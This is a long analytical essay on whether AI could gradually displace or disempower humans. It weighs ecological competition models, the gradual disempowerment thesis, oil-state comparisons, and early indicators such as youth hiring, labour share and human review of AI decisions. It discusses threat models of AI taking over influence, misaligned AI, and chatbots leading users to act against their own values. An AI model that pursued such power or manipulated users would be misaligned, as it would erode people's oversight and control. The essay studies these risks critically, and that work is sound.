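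The percentages describe an evenly spaced grid of starting points, so they are not probabilities for the real world. The mathematical part of the paper also assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It gives every state of society a score that rises with safety and mutual benefit and falls with conflict, and assumes that society always moves in whichever direction raises the score fastest, so society in this model cannot get steadily worse by that measure. Chakraborty proves that every starting point leads to the same stable state if regulation is strong enough compared with the benefits each side gets from the other. The simulations have three different outcomes, so they evidently don't satisfy that condition.

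Lo and Zhao agree with Chakraborty that cooperation between people and AI needs maintenance and that control can be too strict, but their models differ on whether the maintenance will continue. Governance in Chakraborty's simulations tends to recover after a disturbance, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model the people who do the checking can disappear. Chakraborty doesn't examine whether a helpful AI would lose to a less helpful competitor, so the model can't be used to test Hendrycks's argument.

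### How much do the assumptions decide?

In Lo and Zhao's model, humans can go extinct mainly because of the harm term, β₋, which the model assumes rather than derives from food, land, wages or the cost of raising children. If β₋ were zero, no amount of self-directed AI could make the human population shrink. If human growth without AI exceeded the greatest harm AI could do, people would survive even if no AI helped them.

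The assumption is especially doubtful for AI that people pay for. The translation agent whose owner reinvests all the profit would count as harmful, although its customers benefit. It harms the translator who loses work, but whether that harm outweighs the customers' gain depends on prices, wages and who owns the machines. To replace the assumption with evidence, researchers would have to show how self-directed AI reduces births or increases deaths, perhaps by pushing wages below what people need to survive.

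Lo and Zhao's model isn't really one of competitive exclusion. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, each species has a carrying capacity, a limited number of places that rivals can fill. Neither population has one in their model, and when the two coexist both can grow forever. The harm depends on the ratio of AI to people, so a shrinking human population doesn't benefit from having more land or food per person. The model is more useful for judging when selection would favour helpful AI than for judging whether people would die out without it.

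Nobody knows realistic values for the other quantities either. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. The favoured aligned share was large enough for humans in only 2.4 per cent of them, or 36.4 per cent with a reward of 0.20. The remaining cases do not imply human extinction, because the draws assume that AI cannot recover without people, and the model protects humans from extinction under that condition.

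The insurance argument also assumes that instances of the same lineage choose independently whether to help, but copies of one model may well behave alike. If all of them made the same choice in each cycle, selection would favour either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, full alignment would win only if the AI's own recovery capacity were below about 0.6 per cent of the human capacity. If copies chose independently, some helping would survive up to about 20 per cent. Identical choices would therefore give people more help while AI depended on them almost completely, but people would lose all of it much sooner as AI became more self-sufficient.

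Selection in the model can also be slow. In three examples where people removed penalties and rewards but still preferentially repaired helpful instances, AI took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to approach its new favoured share. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Companies retrain and replace AI systems far more often, so their decisions could change AI behaviour long before selection did. Companies make those decisions under competitive pressure, as Hendrycks argued, but neither model includes companies.

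## Could people lose influence while remaining safe and fed?

A firm can replace its translators with AI, and a government can collect taxes from AI companies instead of translators, while everyone still has enough to eat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. Formal authority can outlast real influence, so people might still vote and parliaments might still meet.

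### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People steer institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they also need people. States need taxpayers, for example, and a state that starves them soon runs short of money. Economies need workers, and cultures need people to pass on their stories and customs.

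The need for people shrinks as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for them in paid work, making decisions, producing art and keeping others company. Competition then pushes even reluctant organisations to switch. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, gave the example of surgery in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate will look irresponsible, even if its managers prefer human surgeons.

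Losses in one area then weaken people's defences in others. Suppose translators ask their government to tax machine translation. Firms that have already automated can spend their extra profits on lobbying against the tax, while translators have less money to campaign for it. If the firms win, they grow richer and can lobby harder next time. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* responds to critics who rely on a single safeguard, such as states regulating economies or culture influencing states. Each safeguard is reasonable to propose, but it relies on another system that is also coming to need people less.

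In the past, groups whose customs ruined their members tended to die out or adopt better customs. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, in his telling, believed in neither violence nor sex. If machines did the work and the fighting, a society could hold beliefs that were terrible for its people and still prosper.

The same links between systems could also work in people's favour. Voters who still have power can tax the firms, and the money helps them keep that power. The outcome depends on whether losses spread faster than people can repair them, and the argument doesn't establish which is faster.

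Kulveit and colleagues add that disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people well takes a lot of resources. This step is weaker than the others, because people could lose their influence over an economy that still spent a small part of its wealth on feeding them. Duvenaud replies that someone may come to see even that part as a waste, if the same resources could run millions of simulated beings that seem more deserving. For this to happen, those in charge would have to value the simulated beings and be willing to let people die for their sake.

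### Did states treat people well because they needed them?

Duvenaud thinks citizens have less control over their governments than they suppose. In his view, Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects people's connection to the state to weaken further if the state automates much of its army. A government that depends on conscripts has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd, but it would not have that worry with obedient machines.

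Welfare payments might not restore people's influence. If a government payment were people's only income, Duvenaud argues, they could get richer only by persuading the government to give their group more. Many would become full-time activists, and politics would become more unstable. Governments would then have a reason to reduce their citizens' influence, even while continuing to pay them.

Democracy spread along with industry, as Duvenaud's account would predict. But literacy, cities and organised labour grew at the same time, and any of these could have helped people win rights whether or not the state needed their work. States that have money without needing much work from their citizens provide a better test.

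### What happens in states that live on oil?

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies will likewise earn their money from AI, so spending on schools and healthcare will no longer pay for itself through a more productive workforce. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

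Autocracies with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when autocrats who would rule for decades came to power, and both had resource income of slightly over 8,000 dollars per person a year from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

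Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what the rulers feared. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them and used welfare to reduce its support. In data from many countries, oil states that faced such movements later had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than those that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, perhaps because a ruler cannot easily buy off people who want their own country.

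Oman is therefore an example of people who became healthier and better educated without gaining much say in government. They still had some power, because their rulers had to worry about a revolt. If AI made it cheap to watch and suppress opposition movements, rulers would have less reason to buy them off. A population that its rulers neither needed nor feared might do worse than Oman's.

The evidence on democracy is more disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that resource wealth held democracy back. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least 100 dollars' worth of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, the others became democratic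 more than twice as often, and five times as often when the threshold was raised to 500 dollars.

They attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and rulers could use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters. Lall later reached the same conclusion using a different method for handling missing data. If this explanation is right, AI will free a government from depending on its citizens only when the government can collect a large share of the profits. According to Drago, corporate taxes supplied just 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states.

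These studies also measure how often dictatorships become democracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, but this doesn't show that it destroys existing democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource income helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

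Norway is the most encouraging exception. The state's net cash flow from petroleum was about 664 billion kroner in 2025, roughly 120,000 kroner per resident, and the Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026* describes this income as very important for financing the welfare state. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. The state also still depends on its people. According to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*, taxes other than those on petroleum came to just over 40 per cent of the mainland economy in 2025. So although Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall, it isn't evidence of what a democracy would do if most of its citizens' work had lost its value.

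Oil also never took over the jobs of teachers, police officers or civil servants, whereas AI might. An oil state has to plan for when its oil runs out or its customers switch to other energy, which gives it a reason to educate its people. Drago doubts that AI will ever create such a reason. So the danger may be greater with AI than it was with oil. But none of the oil states is an example of an established democracy that stopped serving its citizens because it no longer needed their work.

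### Firms and states as the competitors

Tractors had no goals, but they displaced horses because farms that used tractors outcompeted farms that used horses. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could displace people in the same way. Firms compete for customers and investment, and states compete for wealth and military strength. If those that use less human labour do better, people lose their roles even when every AI system does exactly as its owner asks.

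The speed depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose automated firms start with a tenth of the translation market, and each year their sales grow by a fifth relative to those of firms that employ translators. They will have nine-tenths of the market after about 24 years. If their relative growth is 2 per cent a year, it will take about 220 years. As in Hardin's savings bank, the side with a constant advantage eventually wins, but slower growth would give people generations to change the law.

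Real firms would probably switch faster, because a firm can change its methods without going bankrupt. Unlike *Paramecium caudatum*, which could not turn into *P. aurelia*, a translation agency can replace its translators with AI over a weekend. Competition then eliminates a way of working, but the agency, its owner and the dismissed translators can all survive. Firms that employ people could therefore be completely excluded without any human deaths.

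In the ecological model, food also exists whether or not the losing species does. Firms, by contrast, get much of their income from wage earners, so if they replaced workers everywhere they would lose many of their customers. They could still produce for owners of capital, governments or other firms, but they would produce different things. Drago expects cafés to struggle while landlords and energy companies prosper.

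Exclusion is a poor model of competition between states. If two countries start with equal economies, and one automates and grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, the first economy will be about 63 per cent larger after 50 years. The second country will have lost relative influence, but it will be richer than before and in no danger of disappearing unless the first attacks it. Duvenaud thinks countries that let people take a meaningful part in decisions will probably be at a disadvantage. Even if he is right, only a large disadvantage or a serious threat of war could force a democracy to abandon its voters.

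Selection can also act on teams within a firm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose output no longer reflects what the people value. If such teams are more efficient than people working alone, they could outcompete them, and more and more important work would drift away from human values. The people on these teams would still have jobs and salaries, so employment figures would not show their loss of influence.

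### Owners and officials keep their legal powers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that humans as a whole are unlikely to lose power, because people own the AI systems and hold public office. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems could earn their own money, their pay might fall to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson expects power to become concentrated in a small group of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than all humans losing power to AI systems that do as they are told.

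This is a strong objection to the claim that no human would be in charge. But most people, like the translator, don't run an AI company or hold a seat in government, so concentrated power would marginalise them too.

Legal rights may also protect people less than they seem to. People who can still work will not starve if they lose their savings, but those who live entirely on investments depend on the government continuing to enforce their property rights. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes, but the King has no say in what it collects. Similarly, a minister might keep signing laws that AI systems had drafted, explained and recommended, without being able to judge them.

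The history of the British monarchy, though, is better evidence that rulers resist losing power than that they lose it without noticing. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Davidson makes a similar point about the present. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If they had honest AI advisers, they would know what was coming, and because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to agree to stop it.

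Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, with AI systems that don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. Firms gain by using them, and people adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Customers come to prefer AI that plays down the risks. A minority still want the truth, but they start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years. Davidson doubts that would happen, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment.

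Handing decisions to AI might also be good for people. Davidson compares humans making decisions when a far more capable AI is available to a 10-year-old making big decisions, and thinks refusing to hand over control to AI that truly served people could be a grave mistake. On this view, people can lose day-to-day control and still get more of what they want. But they would need a way to tell if the AI stopped serving them, and the power to take the decisions back, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as decisive.

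### Could AI strengthen the people it serves?

If each person had an AI working for them, it could help them understand a law, bargain with an employer or organise a campaign. A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compared this kind of AI to prosthetic legs, which the user controls, rather than a sedan chair, which other people carry. *The Intelligence Curse*, a later essay series that develops Drago's argument, proposes that developers eventually align AI directly to individual users. Duvenaud calls the prospect of help from such AI the biggest reason for hope.

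He also gives reasons why it may not be enough. Governments already want AI to refuse to help people build bombs, and they may also want it to refuse to help organise a really effective protest. Officials could then have AI that does whatever they ask while everyone else gets a restricted version. People can also see a disaster coming and be unable to prevent it, as happened before the First World War.

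Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that solving the technical side of alignment would not solve this problem. For example, a loyal AI adviser could tell the translator which party supports a tax on machine translation and help with the campaign, but it couldn't make the agency need a translator again, and the agency would have an adviser too. Personal AI would most help people who already have a vote, savings or a union, because they could act on its advice.

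### Can people coordinate to stop it?

Gradual change gives people time to react. Davidson thinks people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and that they would all have a strong reason to fix it if everyone were losing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have also organised against new technologies, reinterpreted them and changed how others used them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

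The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that economic pressure and AI's influence on culture could make coordination harder. But Jedlička is right that they give no reason to expect resistance to fail every time. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives. If so, people might keep their influence, but only after serious conflict.

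*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people would never resist some losses. They can recognise the loss of a job or a vote, but culture shapes what they want in the first place. If AI gradually changed their tastes and values, they would feel they had changed their own minds and see nothing to resist. This is possible, but the argument is hard to test because a lack of protest could mean either that people were content or that AI had altered their values.

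The economic and political side of the problem, at least, is visible. CBS News covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. People have also begun to act on what they can see. Politis counted at least 300 American cities, towns and counties that had banned or suspended new data centres.

Local opponents have stopped some of the data centres that some of the world's richest companies wanted to build. This is good evidence that people can still notice a harm, organise and win, and it counts against any claim that AI companies already control local politics. It also supports Jedlička's view that growth in AI provokes opposition.

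But residents can see what a data centre does to their landscape and water supply, so the bans are weak evidence that people would resist the hidden cultural change that *Memetic Capture* describes. Data centres are probably unusually unpopular in the places that ban them, so those places may not represent the country. A developer refused by one town can build in another, and firms in the first town can still use the AI that runs there. If enough places refused, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, which would slow the replacement of workers. However, the International Energy Agency still expects the world's data centres to roughly double their electricity use by 2030.

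A law to keep people in their jobs would also be harder to sustain than a ban on data centres. A town that rejects a data centre gives up some tax revenue and construction work, but avoids the noise and the demand on its water supply. A country that required human translators would raise costs for every exporter that needed a translation, while competitors abroad used cheaper machine translation. Voters could still choose such a law, or tax the machines and share the proceeds. But towns have passed their bans while companies and governments still depend on people's work and taxes, so we can't tell from the bans how much influence voters would have without that dependence.

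## What early signs would show that humans are being displaced, and what do they show now?

A falling head count is a late sign of displacement because established adults can live for years after conditions worsen for their young, as red squirrels do in woods that grey squirrels have entered. The Neanderthal from Goyet looked genetically healthy shortly before her people's numbers apparently collapsed. For earlier warning, ecologists track how many young join a population, how much ground it occupies and how fast it recovers from setbacks. Researchers can look for similar signs of human displacement in jobs, incomes and decisions.

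### Why numbers fall last

Ecologists call the arrival of new adults recruitment. Suppose a forest has 1,000 trees of a slow-growing species, and each year 10 die and 10 saplings replace them. If a rival shades out half the saplings, recruitment halves at once, but the forest still has 995 of the trees after a year and about 950 after ten. A fall in recruitment can be a false alarm, though. Oaks and beeches drop plenty of seed in some years and almost none in others, so one poor year for saplings, or for the squirrels that eat the seed, is weak evidence of decline.

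A population's range can shrink while its best habitat stays full. Someone who counted red squirrels only in a large conifer forest would see little change while grey squirrels took over the broadleaf woods around it. But a range can also seem to shrink because fewer people are looking.

The third sign, slower recovery, is easiest to see on the island of sheep and goats. Suppose both species can grow by 20 per cent a year with plenty of room, and a hard winter kills a few goats. Without competition, the goats' shortfall halves about every three and a half years. With competition, sheep take some of the space the dead goats left, and the goats have to displace those sheep to recover fully. The table gives the halving time once the sheep have adjusted, using the same competition coefficient for both species.

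| Competition coefficient | Goats on the island | Time for the goats' shortfall to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 533 | 11 years |
| 0.7 | 314 | 27 years |
| 0.8 | 111 | 94 years |
| 0.82 | 49 | 224 years |

The goats disappear once the coefficient passes a point just above 0.83, and their recovery time grows without limit as the coefficient approaches that point. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. Researchers have produced it in laboratory populations of yeast and water fleas by gradually making conditions worse. In the wild they usually look for it indirectly. When recovery is slow, each year's numbers resemble the previous year's more closely, and the swings get wider. The goats' decline would show in their numbers anyway, but the sign is most useful for populations that hold steady until they suddenly collapse, as can happen with an Allee effect.

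Critical slowing down is known to give false alarms. A population's numbers also swing more widely when the weather becomes more variable, even if the population is no closer to collapse. A researcher who searches only the records of populations that later collapsed will sometimes find the pattern by chance. A sudden shock, such as the arrival of squirrelpox, may also cause a collapse without warning.

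A population can take a long time to die out after the cause of its extinction appears. If the coefficients on the island jumped from 0.7 to 0.9 and stayed there, the last goat would die a little over 300 years later. In 1994 Tilman and three colleagues gave the name "extinction debt" to extinctions that have been set in motion but haven't happened yet. Ecologists often estimate the debt by comparing a newly isolated patch of forest with an old one of the same size. If the new patch has 50 species and the old one 40, they infer that the new patch will lose about 10. That estimate is too high if the old patch always had fewer species. The extinctions can also be prevented if conditions improve in time. If the coefficients on the island fell back to 0.7 after a century, when about 40 goats were left, the goats would recover.

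### Matching signs for people

Suppose 40,000 translators each work for 40 years, so that every year 1,000 retire and 1,000 beginners replace them. If firms start hiring 28 per cent fewer beginners, the profession shrinks by only 7 per cent in the first ten years and takes 40 years to shrink by 28 per cent. Displacement would therefore show up much earlier in the hiring of young people than in total employment.

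Another sign would be workers receiving a smaller share of income, which should happen if firms need less human work. If governments come to depend on AI profits, as some depend on oil, taxes on work should supply a smaller share of their revenue. AI decisions that nobody checks would be a sign that people are losing control of decisions. The counterpart of slow recovery is how well a hospital or a power grid copes when its AI fails. This matters because, in Lo and Zhao's model, people lose the ability to manage without AI when it rarely fails. Direct competition for resources would raise data centres' share of electricity use, which was about 1.7 per cent in 2025.

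Kulveit and colleagues proposed a partly different list. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), they would measure how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how much companies rely on it for their biggest decisions, how much culture it creates, and how much policymakers and the legal system use it. They set no threshold for action on any of these measures, so the readings in the table below are rough.

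| Sign | What would count for displacement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Young people entering exposed jobs | Entry keeps falling in good years as well as bad, and those shut out find no comparable work | Entry recovers with the economy, or young people find other jobs at similar pay |
| Labour's share of income | It falls much faster than before for several years, and real pay falls too | It holds steady, or real pay rises and most people own some capital |
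| Government revenue from labour | Taxes on work dwindle, and so does spending on the public | The revenue holds steady, or voters replace it with taxes on AI and keep their benefits |
| Decisions without human review | Reviewers approve almost everything, miss obvious errors or lose their jobs | Reviewers catch errors and can take decisions back |
| Essential services without AI | Each failure takes longer to repair, and the people who knew the manual method have left | Staff practise working without AI and manage it |

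### Are young people still getting in?

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that remained ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

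Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent.

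The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave them. This resembles what happens to red squirrels where greys are present. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used the chatbot Claude mainly to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks.

Education is the biggest complication. Young workers' employment diverged by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work too left a gap of 8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Employers may have needed fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI could also affect employment through education, since language models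 are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

The exposed and less exposed occupations had also started to diverge before ChatGPT's release, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

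Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens firms' incentive to hire young people. But in the American data, adjusting for remote work alone reduced the 18-point difference only to about 15 points, so remote work probably explains a small part of it at most.

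French data show a similar fall in hiring. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, used administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 to study permanent contracts among people aged 21 to 29. Interpreters and translators were among the occupations most exposed to AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires since November 2022 had fallen by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer such hires a year in exposed jobs.

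Departures fell almost as much as hiring, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. If firms in an exposed occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, they would now hire 72 and lose 77, so their young workforce would shrink by only 5 a year. Young translators looking for a first permanent job have fewer openings, but those who already have jobs are more likely to keep them. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

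In Canada, by contrast, AI does not appear to be the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The study compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI was more likely to replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the jobs where it was more likely to replace people.

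Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell further, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. But it had risen above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Mehdi also pointed to American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration, which make AI's effect hard to isolate.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The American study counted people in full-time jobs, the French one counted new permanent contracts, and the Canadian one used a hiring rate for an age group that includes teenagers. Teenagers' summer jobs in shops are weak evidence about whether firms still want junior analysts. Surveys also reach far fewer people than payroll records, so they can miss a change confined to a few occupations. But the payroll records came from firms that survived and stayed with one payroll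 company, and these may not represent the economy. The American gap was also smaller in national surveys, so dismissing the Canadian result would be unwise.

Other Canadian evidence is also mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, published by Statistics Canada in January 2026, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. The Bank of Canada found that people in highly exposed occupations have faced a greater risk of unemployment since 2019, because those out of work had more trouble finding jobs. They lost or left jobs at about the same rate as people in less exposed occupations. This is consistent with AI displacing people through reduced hiring, but a rise that dates from 2019 may have more to do with the pandemic or other changes than with chatbots.

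In Sweden, researchers used records of the whole workforce up to June 2025. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6.5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. This comparison helps rule out the explanation that firms with many exposed jobs were doing badly. The researchers attributed the wider drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

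Young people are probably finding it harder to enter some occupations exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible contributor in the United States, France and Sweden. Early displacement would look like this, but so would a temporary hiring slump that hit office jobs hardest. The US gap has widened through mid-2026, which makes a short slump less likely.

### Pay and taxes

In the first quarter of 2026, American workers received 54.1 per cent of what businesses outside farming produced, down from 65 per cent in the early 1950s. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site Indeed, calls this the lowest share on record. Displacement by AI would lower the share, but much of the fall came before generative AI. The share has fallen by an average of about 0.15 percentage points a year since the early 1950s. A fall of one percentage point a year for several years would be about seven times as fast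 and much harder to explain by older trends.

Even if labour's share of income falls, AI might not be the cause. The share also falls when firms face less competition and raise prices, or when they move work abroad. It usually moves with the business cycle, because profits change faster than wages. And if a few workers, such as AI engineers, become very well paid, average pay can stay steady while pay falls for workers whose jobs AI can do.

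Real pay is a better guide to whether people are getting poorer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026) reports that hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026. The second quarter alone looked much worse, with pay falling at an annual rate of 3.1 per cent. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that the average private-sector working week has barely moved from about 34 hours. Flat pay and steady hours are disappointing in a growing economy, but they are far from a fall towards the subsistence wage.

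Governments' dependence on workers is harder to judge, because it could shrink while total tax revenue held up. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions supply roughly half of tax revenue. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and labour's share of income falls from 54 to 44 per cent. Total revenue drops by only about 4 per cent, but the share of revenue that comes from wages falls from 64 to 54 per cent.

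A smaller contribution from wages to government revenue can be a good sign, because it could mean that voters have used their influence to tax AI and share the proceeds. This indicator is therefore informative only alongside what governments do with the money, such as whether they still pay for schools when they need fewer skilled workers. Employment in the American payroll data is still rising, so the wages that governments tax have not yet disappeared. Any large shift in revenue would probably come later than the changes in hiring.

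### Who still checks the work?

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of early uses of generative AI at more than 20 companies, mainly in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The researchers interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers, and found people moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, stopped talking to customers and instead oversaw a bot that did.

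Armstrong and Shah compare this to earlier automation. Machinists once guided a mill by hand and now watch it follow a program, and pilots have supervised autopilots since the 1950s. Supervising machines can be interesting and well paid, as in nuclear power stations, or dull and poorly paid, as in many factories. The companies' AI tools had no consistent effect on how much skill people needed, and employees often had considerable freedom in how they used the tools.

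When a worker moves into supervision, that person could now be directing much more work than before. The move could also be the last step before the company decides it needs no supervisor. The study doesn't show which is happening, because it describes a selected group of companies and doesn't count how many decisions went unchecked. It does show that managers still have choices about how to use AI, which is some evidence against the view that competition leaves them none.

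Supervisors may approve work without really checking it. Someone who approves 1,000 translated passages in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The employer could test the reviewer by inserting 20 passages with known errors. A reviewer who catches 18 is still in control of quality, but if the reviewer catches only 2, the approvals are close to a formality, even though company records show that a human reviewed every passage.

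EconoTimes describes a position paper from August 2026 in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn of two ways this could happen. People who are constantly asked to approve an AI agent's actions may pay less attention to each one, and people who no longer do the work may lose the skill to judge it. These are plausible arguments rather than measurements. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would test them directly, especially if employers repeated the test with the same reviewers every year.

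People also hand judgement to chatbots in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of chatbot use, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might leave users with false beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases came up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. In some, users had the chatbot write messages to people close to them and apparently sent the messages unchanged. Such conversations became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others.

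One in a thousand is a low rate, but it would still allow up to 100,000 severe cases in every 100 million conversations. The researchers could see the risk in a conversation but usually not what the person did next. The rise over time might also reflect a change in who uses chatbots, or in what they feel comfortable telling them. People let priests, parents and horoscopes make personal decisions for them long before chatbots existed. Better evidence of lost influence would be that regular users had become worse at making such decisions on their own. A study could test this by having some of them stop using chatbots for a few months.

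### Managing without AI

Hospitals, tax offices and electricity grids could hold drills to test how well they work without AI, much as airline pilots who usually supervise an autopilot practise emergencies in a simulator. Each could switch off its AI for one day a year, under a comparable workload each time, and record how much of the normal work staff completed. If a hospital managed 90 per cent in the first drill and 60 per cent in the fifth, it would be losing the ability to do without AI, even if the AI had never failed in between.

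A fall like that can also have an innocent explanation. The hospital might be using AI to treat patients it could not have treated before. The important measure is whether it could still do its earlier work without AI, and how quickly it could relearn what it had lost. No statistical office appears to publish this. Many organisations might find out only during an outage, when being unable to cope would do serious harm.

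### Why ordinary automation looks similar

Most of these signs would also have appeared during earlier waves of automation. Armstrong and Shah recall a 1956 hearing in the US Capitol where witnesses were excited about new computing technology and the trade union leader George Meany asked whether it would cause "large-scale social dislocations". Employment kept growing for decades afterwards.

Telephone operators are a closer comparison with today's young workers. From the 1920s, American telephone companies replaced them with mechanical switches, and young women lost one of their most common first jobs. Later groups of young women mostly found other work, such as in offices and restaurants, but many existing operators did worse. Someone tracking only the hiring of young operators in the 1920s would have seen it collapse and might have wrongly predicted that young women would have no place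 in the economy.

Companies' own explanations for redundancies are not much help, because firms sometimes use AI as a cover for cuts they would have made anyway, as a paper from DG Trésor, part of France's economics ministry, warns. The paper concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Firms' expectations are a little more informative. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Even an accurate forecast would not show where the workers would go.

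The first sign that would distinguish displacement from ordinary automation is that people who lose one role do not find another. The American payroll data allow a rough check. In November 2022, about 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment in those occupations then fell by 11 per cent, which reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in the occupations that employed the other 43 per cent added back about 4 per cent. The net loss was about 2 per cent, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11 per cent.

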